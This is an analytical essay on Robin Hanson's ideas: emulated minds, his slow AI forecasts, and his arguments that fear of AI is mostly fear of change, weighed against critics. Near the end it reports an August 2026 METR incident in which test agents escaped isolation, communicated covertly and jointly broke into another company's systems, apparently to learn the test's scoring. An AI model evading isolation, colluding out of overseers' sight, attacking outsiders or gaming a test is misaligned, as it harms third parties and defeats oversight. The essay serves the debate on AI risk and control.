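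This is persuasive about crude tweaks, but it assumes brains will stay too complicated to redesign. McCluskey counts that among the book's most uncertain assumptions. Hanson limits his claim to the early em era and offers no long-term assurances. That era could end very soon, because thousands of fast copies would each have a thousand subjective years to study their own minds in a single calendar year.

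Caplan thinks ems would be inhuman from the start, because their makers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, and keep the copies as slaves. He argued on Econlib (2016) that makers would do this because docile slaves are more profitable, since their owners needn't spend anything on forcing them to obey. If ems were like this, he argues, most of what the book infers from ordinary human behaviour would be wrong.

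Hanson replies that men in the United States, France and Germany worked around 70 hours a week in the early nineteenth century and were still recognisably human. He adds that threats and pain help mainly with routine physical labour and don't motivate the world's most productive people. In *Caplan Debate Status* he also addresses slavery, arguing that because the first scans would destroy the brain, the first people scanned would either have to expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. He challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. Caplan judged them 80% wrong, while Hanson, using Caplan's own list, counted 63%.

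Caplan never gave much evidence that ems would lack personalities. But Hanson's 1994 essay supports a milder version of Caplan's view, in which ems can have full personalities but still come from a group selected for accepting terms that almost everyone else would refuse. The essay predicts that lenders would seek out "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values", and that copies of these people would soon dominate.

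Caplan's other main complaint is about monthly doubling, which he calls the book's "single craziest claim". Given zoning, regulation and scarce resources, he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson answers that such obstacles may delay the start of a new era, as they probably delayed farming and industry, but that a city or nation that removed them could quickly dominate the rest. This explains why someone would eventually try to remove them, but it doesn't show that the economy could double the supply of everything it needs in a month.

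Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who worked with Hanson at the Future of Humanity Institute, was more sympathetic. In his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he complains that the book does too little to persuade readers that emulation is possible. He also repeats the familiar warning that each detail added to a scenario makes it more vivid but less likely. Hanson had allowed for this by putting the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand. He still expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of futures in which his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% of all futures.

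### Which would come first?

The gap between 30% and 10% depends largely on whether ems arrive before other machines can do most human work. Hanson thought ems would come first, and he expected other AI to be less than halfway to human ability when they arrived.

His main evidence came from asking researchers about their own fields. In *AI Progress Estimate*, a blog post from 2012, he guessed that work on probability in AI had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years, without speeding up. A few colleagues with long experience roughly agreed. At that pace, the full distance would take 200 to 400 years.

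Hanson kept asking until 2017 and added the answers to the post. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, and Murray Shanahan said 10% for representing knowledge. Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping, though he had seen progress accelerate. Claire Cardie said 20% for language, and Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems, his field, had passed human ability twenty years earlier.

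Hanson's sample was informal and included about fifteen people. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the same arithmetic to 107 responses from a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. It found a median time to human-level AI of 36 years, counted from 2020, compared with 372 years for Hanson's sample.

Hanson suggested that the difference came from experience, because he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. AI Impacts found that the answers of the eight such people in the larger survey did imply a longer wait, 142 years, while the answers of those with less than ten years implied only 24. Newcomers may have overrated recent successes. But if most of the progress was recent, the veterans' averages would include earlier, slower years and understate the current pace. Two-thirds of the larger sample said progress in their field was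 speeding up.

Hanson held to his view when AI Impacts interviewed him in September 2019, saying that human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several. He compared the excitement of the time to earlier booms, when people had also pointed to astonishing demonstrations. He said he would be very surprised to find a researcher with broad experience who thought the field was almost there. He also doubted that anyone could yet reproduce all the small, messy things an insect does. Because he expected progress in many small steps, he thought a surprise within a few years was much less likely than a one-in-200 chance each year would suggest.

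This forecast did poorly over the next seven years. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI experts had underestimated progress, and professional forecasters and the public had underestimated it by more. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote in September that he no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem.

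Machines remain weaker at some things than others, and Aaronson mentioned that he still unloads his own dishwasher. But Hanson's extrapolation implied that AI would have covered barely a tenth of the remaining distance by now, and no reasonable reading of the record fits so little progress. His method assumed that each field of AI would advance at its own steady pace, but large language models then advanced many fields at once. Asking experienced people about past progress was sensible, but it could not reveal a method that most of them had never used.

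Hanson did not bring his dates forward in his 2023 recap of his position. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to that recap, quotes him as still expecting the economic transition "sometime in the next few centuries", which is, if anything, later than the book's "next century or so".

Brain emulation has moved much more slowly. In 2016 Alexander noted that researchers were still struggling to simulate a nematode, a worm with about 300 neurons, and that a $1.3 billion attempt to simulate part of a rat's brain had famously failed. Researchers have made progress since then. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A simple simulation based on the diagram correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming, though it treated nearly all neurons as alike. In April 2025 the MICrONS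 project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex.

A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly's. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of the chemistry that determines how each cell responds, which Hanson's cell models would have to supply. Computers are far ahead of his other two technologies, scans and cell models.

Alexander had predicted from the history of technology that AI would arrive before brain emulations. Engineers built cars without copying muscles and aeroplanes without copying flapping wings, because biology is hard even to imitate. Hanson was right, though, that people could obtain capable minds without understanding how they work. Training networks on human writing turned out to be far easier than scanning brains.

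### What carries over to other AI

The scenario's main economic argument doesn't depend on ems. Sandberg noted in 2016 that growth should rise sharply whenever capital can be turned almost directly into labour, whether the workers are ems or some other AI. A survey of growth theory by Korinek and Trammell reached a similar result. Korinek, who now studies the economics of AI at Anthropic, warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years, according to Cole's *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (2026).

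The wage mechanism also applies to any machine that can do whole jobs. Current AI still can't do some tasks, which are weak links of the kind Jones describes, and people may earn more from those tasks for a while. Prices may also stay above running costs. Hanson expected in 1994 that trained ems would sell, like software, for well above the cost of making another copy, so that their owners could recover the cost of training. AI companies have the same reason to charge more than running costs.

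Spurs and clans have close counterparts too. Companies start many copies of a model for single tasks and shut them down afterwards, and a handful of model families handle most of the work. But a model's character comes from training, and developers train models to follow instructions. Caplan's docile workers describe what developers are trying to build better than Hanson's ambitious, sociable ems do.

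Most of the book's sociology has no such counterpart. Hanson inferred how ems would love, worship, swear and form teams from the fact that they would be copies of people, which other AIs are not. His hope for human retirees is weaker with other AIs for the same reason. It relied partly on shared laws and markets, which AIs could also depend on, and a footnote to the 1994 essay extends the argument to any AI capable of wanting to revolt. But it also relied on ems having human friends and facing a vulnerable retirement of their own, and an AI that was never human may have neither.

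## Is fear of AI a fear of change?

Hanson has extended his hopes for human retirees in an em economy to a future with AIs of every kind. He argued in 2009 that people could live safely among powerful robots if both were under the same law, and he returned to the subject after ChatGPT frightened many people. He thinks that if foom is very unlikely, most of what they fear from AI would happen in any long future, because descendants grow stronger than their ancestors and want different things.

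He made the case most fully in the spring of 2023, in the blog post *AI Risk Again* and the essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, which appeared in the online magazine Quillette. Between their publication, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a petition for a six-month pause in AI research, and Yudkowsky called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide shutdown.

### AIs as managers

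An agency problem arises when it is hard to get an agent, such as an employee, to act in the interest of whoever hired him. Leaders of organisations often use their positions to gain at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers, and economists call these gains rents. In *AI Risk Again*, Hanson treats the size of these rents as a rough measure of how badly people control their organisations. People who are culturally distant from the leaders, such as the poor, typically lose more. But competition keeps the rents tolerable, even though a large organisation is already a kind of superintelligence compared with any one person.

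Humans would be slower and less competent than the AIs running future businesses, and culturally more distant from them than from human managers. Hanson thinks people could tolerate managers extracting rents two or four times as high as today's. As an invented example, if managers now divert 5% of a company's earnings, a fourfold rise would cost the owners 20%. They would still get rich in an economy that doubled every few months. Some ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but he expects each venture to be a small part of the world economy.

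Hanson adds in the Quillette essay that the companies that make AIs and the customers who use them roughly choose the values implicit in what the AIs do. They also bear most of the consequences of the AIs' mistakes, so they have good reason to test and monitor the systems.

In the comments on the LessWrong linkpost *What Are Reasonable AI Fears? by Robin Hanson, 2023*, one reader called this the crux, because he thought people could not even roughly choose an AI's values with current technology. Another disagreed, noting that GPT-4 behaved much better after its developers trained it on human feedback. A third thought that choosing the values roughly would not be good enough for a very capable system.

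*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* raises a broader doubt that we can learn much from managing groups of people about managing something far more intelligent than any of them. Someone, evidently Hanson, replied beneath it that an AI gets that far ahead only after a foom, so its superintelligence cannot explain why its owners missed the early growth. But a commenter pointed out that owners could miss it for ordinary reasons. In 2023 developers had no good measure of dangerous abilities and nothing that would automatically halt a training run. A company that did halt one might also lose impatient staff, and their knowledge of the new method, to a less careful rival.

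Hanson is right that a badly behaved AI need not be a catastrophe if many other AIs are as capable. His evidence about the size of the problem is weaker. He notes that the economic literature offers no support for the idea that rents grow with the gap in intelligence between agent and owner. But that literature is about human agents, and its models usually assume that someone can enforce a contract, so we can learn little from it about agents that are much more capable than every judge and auditor.

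### A law for unlike minds

Hanson's answer to the enforcement problem is law. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he says he asked his students what sort of robots they wanted in future, and most wanted weak ones that were stupid, short-lived and easily killed. At a workshop that week, two dozen experts were willing to accept impressive robots but thought it very important to give them the right values.

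Hanson thought both groups had missed the point. Someone forced to emigrate would want a country where people would buy what she could offer, sell her useful things cheaply and leave her property alone. She would not look for a country of sickly, stupid people, or choose one by its answers to a survey of values. A retired emigrant would not even need buyers. Once robots far surpass humans, Hanson argues, humans will be in the retiree's position and will mostly need the robots to respect property. Humans would be safest if the robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

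He doesn't think this requires kindness. Working adults could band together today, kill retired people and take their savings. In the Quillette essay, he says they don't, mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval. Anyone who started such a seizure would also have to worry about being the next target.

*Might Law Save Us from Uncaring AI*, a response to Hanson's claim, works out when this protection would hold. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. Law is in effect a promise by a very large group to side with anyone who is attacked. To break it, plotters must secretly recruit allies who hold most of the world's power, and anyone they approach may report them. Many possible recruits would also fear for their own property, because a successful robbery makes the next one easier to organise. The protection doesn't depend on human feelings, and it can cover weak members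 as long as there are many strong ones and no small group dominates.

The protection weakens if society has one obvious dividing line. If everyone expects the strong to side with each other against humans, the strong can act together without plotting. They also have less reason to fear being robbed next, because they can expect the robbery to stop at the line. The post therefore recommends a mixture of many kinds of robots and part-human beings, with trade and friendship across the line, and warns against separate laws for humans and machines.

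*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* makes a different objection. Those who want AIs to have the right values mean that AIs should care whether people get what they want, not that they should share people's tastes. Hanson is right that it matters little to most people whether a stranger shares their tastes, but having AIs that care whether people get what they want would be far better than trading with them. Law is second best, though valuable if nobody can reliably give AIs such values.

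### Could AIs unite against humans?

Colonial history is the most difficult comparison for Hanson's view of law. European powers fought one another for centuries and still divided up much of the world. A native ruler would have been disastrously wrong to expect the treaties that protected European states to protect his own people. Yudkowsky expects that twenty superintelligences with different goals would similarly cooperate with one another but not with humanity.

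Hanson finds it plausible that AIs will become powerful, but not that they will naturally unite against people. When a critic compared humans facing AIs to horses facing humans, he replied that horses did not build humans or bring them into horse society to each serve a particular horse.

The critic responded by imagining an Atlantis whose people hire European servants and craftsmen on their own terms but forbid themselves to learn European science. Three centuries later, Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. It is hard to believe that the Atlanteans would still be in charge just because the Europeans had arrived as servants. The ban on learning stands for humans' inability to keep up with AIs.

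Colonial powers seldom gave native peoples the legal standing they gave one another, so the comparison fits the warning about dividing lines well. It shows what can happen without shared law more clearly than what would happen with it. Present law draws such a line between humans and AIs, since AIs are property and cannot own any. The shared legal system Hanson relies on would have to be built, and he doesn't explain how to do that while humans still have the power to set the terms.

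There is now some evidence on whether AIs cooperate unprompted. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another during a security test, had found a way to communicate, and that hundreds had joined in breaking into another company's systems. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

This counts against Hanson's confidence in testing and monitoring, because the agents got out of control during a test. It also shows that AIs can form a large working group their developer never intended. But the agents came from one company and shared one task, so their cooperation is weak evidence about whether AIs with rival owners would unite. They also did not appear to want power over people. The episode is similar in scale to the coup Hanson describes inside a single venture, from which the rest of the world recovers easily. However, the victim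 was an outsider, whereas Hanson expects makers and customers to bear most of the losses.

### Descendants with different values

If law might fail, people have a strong reason to care what AIs want. Hanson replies that people have never been able to secure the values of those who come after them. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, another post from 2023, he starts by assuming that human cultures can vary enormously and that, over the past 100,000 years, they have changed at rates that roughly track technology and the economy. He also assumes that those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

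If culture changed fifty times as fast as it does now, a person who lived 70 years would see 3,500 years' worth of change at today's rate. People would live among descendants who had become strangers to them and held most of the power. Hanson calls such descendants "unaligned", the word AI researchers use for systems whose goals differ from their makers' goals. He considers even a peaceful retirement "far from assured" in a world that changes as much in ten years as ours would in a thousand.

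He then compares this future with foom, which would happen at a faster speed that he finds implausible, and in which a single victorious AI would be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans. The remaining difference is that the descendants would be made of metal and mathematics instead of flesh, and he doubts that this can matter so much. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, written after conversations with people who worry about AI, he notes that younger human generations might also deceive their elders, revolt and take their property, and he asks why anyone should fear this more from AIs.

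Hanson argues that people will shape AIs to fit roles that humans now fill, in answer to the suggestion that AIs are too alien to count as descendants. He grants that AI could in principle have almost any values, but expects its values to stay fairly close to ours in the shorter run. An August 2023 interview in his *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* list is headlined "AIs will be our kids, not our killers". Language models learn from human writing, which supports his view up to a point.

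Several listeners to a recorded conversation with Hanson disputed the comparison in comments on *Robin Hanson and I Talk About AI Risk*. One argued that children usually turn out well because human brains constrain what they learn, and that a language model imitates people without such a brain. That listener also listed things people in very different cultures enjoy, such as music, a good meal and a child's laughter. Another worried that AIs might replace happy human lives without feeling anything themselves. A related objection is that machines that fill the world with factories might have no values at all, and then nothing worth calling a descendant would survive.

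Hanson's argument shows that making AIs safe would not keep the future as people now want it. One listener, who disagreed with him about much else, accepted this and called value drift a separate and similarly urgent problem. But the argument doesn't show that AI adds little to the danger. All human cultures so far have shared nearly the same brain, which has limited how much their values could differ. People can also accept that their grandchildren will have strange opinions and still object strongly to a future without any grandchildren.

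### The charge of othering

Hanson thinks prejudice explains much of the fear. He uses "othering" to mean treating AIs as a hostile out-group because they differ from us. In the Quillette essay, he writes that people do this when they expect a conflict, because a group that refuses to trade or negotiate with an enemy can present a united front. He argues that over the last few centuries, trading with former enemies has usually worked better than trying to isolate or destroy them. In the conclusion of his 2022 post on waiting, quoted in *Robin Hanson Asks Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, he compares worries about AI with worries about immigrants and about giving the young too much freedom to question traditions.

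Hanson has not softened this view. He begins his September 25, 2026 post, "Don't Other AIs", by asking the chatbot Grok 4.6 to summarise how humans usually other one another.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith responded to this charge in a series of essays on otherness and control. Like Hanson, he is wary of the wish to control everything that comes after us. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), he quotes Hanson's simplest explanation of why opinions about AI vary, that "some of us 'other' the AIs more", and agrees that Hanson has noticed a real tension. Carlsmith grants that worry about AI risk is fear of an uncontrolled other, but asks whether such fear is always the bad kind of othering.

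Fear of AI isn't always a fear of change. Fearing a stranger because of his accent is prejudice, but fearing him because he may be about to attack is not. Whether the fear of attack is justified depends on how likely the attack is, and we can't learn that from a theory about why people feel afraid. Most people who worry about AI also point to particular dangers, such as AI systems having hidden goals.

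Hanson also has a more practical argument against othering, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If humans treat AIs as one hostile bloc, they make it easier for AIs to unite. In the Quillette essay, he warns against enslaving AIs that could resent it, because a revolt could be terribly destructive. Freeing them would cost owners little, since AI wages, like those of ems, would stay close to running costs. This makes sense for AIs that want freedom and would obey the law once free, but freeing an AI with hidden, hostile aims would remove a safeguard.

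### Half, or less than one in a hundred

Foom has kept coming up in Hanson's debates since 2023. In the part of the Quillette essay quoted in the LessWrong linkpost, he puts the chance that an AI fooms and kills everyone at "much less than one percent". His estimate is so low because he thinks many things must go wrong together. One project must find a huge advance that works across many tasks and keep it secret. The resulting system must become an agent with its own plans, its values must change radically, and its owners must fail to notice.

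If six independent conditions each had a one-in-three chance, an invented figure, all six would hold about once in 700 cases. A reader of the linkpost argued that some of these conditions are unnecessary or already met. An AI's values needn't change if they were wrong from the start, and companies were already building agents. Removing those two conditions leaves four, which would all hold about once in 80 cases. The remaining conditions are not independent, because an AI capable of a great leap would also be better at hiding it.

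*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* calls whether software can suddenly become vastly superhuman a "huge crux", and argues that most of Hanson's reasoning about rents and coups takes the answer for granted. It also criticizes his reliance on historical trends, arguing that nobody would use past growth rates to judge whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York could wipe out humanity. They would first work out what the bomb does, and only then ask whether any trend applied. A reply that appears to be Hanson's says that his critic offers no other basis for estimating how fast AI will improve, and that mere possibility cannot support so many unlikely assumptions.

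In 2024 Hanson debated Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the risk of extinction from AI. Shapira put the chance of doom near 50% and gave Hanson's figure as below 1%. The gap comes mainly from disagreement about whether a single system could outgrow everything that might check it, and whether past growth is a good guide to that. Disagreement over law or prejudice could hardly produce so large a gap.

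Hanson's figure of below 1% can also mislead, because it doesn't cover extermination by ems, for which he had allowed a probability of up to 30% in his debate with Caplan. The figure is little comfort to someone who counts the death of all biological humans as doom, whoever causes it.

### Waiting, liability and insurance

Because Hanson thinks catastrophe is this unlikely and far off, he would spend little on it now. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that people would know more about the problem later, and that money spent now would not be available then. He made the case again in *Why not wait on AI risk?* (Hanson, 2022), and complained that for years nobody in the discussion had engaged with him. In *AI Risk Again* he compares early AI safety work to an attempt in the year 1500 to control twentieth-century weapons and organisations. He would rather save the money, or use it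 to improve control of existing organisations, for example with decision markets, in which people bet on the results of possible choices.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts that control is as hard to plan in advance as this suggests. But nobody in 1500 expected that within a decade or two they would face something cleverer than a hundred geniuses, which might kill everyone if they failed to control it. Waiting was reasonable for someone who thought human-level AI was a century away. Hanson also said he would work harder on controls "when we better see concrete serious control problems". A break-in by hundreds of cooperating agents is a concrete problem, so by his own rule it is time to work harder on controls.

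He does support extending liability law, and perhaps requiring AI makers to carry enough insurance, where an AI's failures could hurt outsiders more than its makers. The 2026 break-in is the kind of harm this would cover. Liability works less well for the largest disasters because no company or insurer could pay for them.

Hanson also takes sudden mass unemployment seriously. He divides the world into AIs, those who own AIs or the things AIs need (hardware, energy, patents and land), and everyone else. Almost everyone today is in the last group, and if AI took over quickly, most of them might starve without enough charity.

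Hanson objects to the common proposal that governments tax local AI activity to pay everyone a basic income, because the new industry may be concentrated in a few places, leaving other governments little to tax. He prefers "robots-took-most-jobs insurance". The insurer would hold a worldwide portfolio of the assets that AIs need and pay out only if AI suddenly took most jobs. Those assets would be worth most in that event, so the insurer could afford to pay. But people would have to buy the policies beforehand, and those who live on wages have the least to spare. Hanson suggests that benefactors could buy policies for others, which would make the scheme depend on charity unless governments bought the policies.

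### The cost of stopping change

People who want to keep the future close to present values would need to do much more than regulate AI. Cultures would keep changing even without AI, so somebody would need enough power to control change across the world. Hanson says in the Quillette essay that such control may be worth considering, but that AI is not the fundamental problem. In May 2023 he asked his blog readers to imagine a future in which people had somehow permanently prevented any AI that might take control.

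Hanson thinks a temporary halt to AI development could easily become permanent. In *AI Risk Again* he argues that regulation prompted by nightmare scenarios has kept nuclear power from most of its potential for seventy years. He also notes that people have feared sudden and complete automation about every thirty years since the 1930s, and were wrong each time. He thinks progress has survived partly because most people cannot picture the future clearly enough to vote against it.

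The nuclear example is a fair warning about how long a restriction can last. But limiting a few very large AI projects, even by international agreement, is far less sweeping than controlling all cultural change. One listener to the 2023 conversation wanted time to learn which kinds of drift are good before allowing much of it, and pointed out that a million-year pause would be short compared with the billion years that may be available. Hanson would rather accept some drift than risk a civilisation that never spreads to the stars.

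Hanson himself has lately worried more about drift. Nearly all of his posts in September and October 2026 concern morality and culture. He opens one, "Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift", by recalling how wary the ancient world was of most change. In another he warns that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to adapt that don't involve mass death and fragmentation. He fears change that nothing corrects when it goes wrong, rather than change as such. The same worry applies to AIs, whose values could change much faster than any human culture's.
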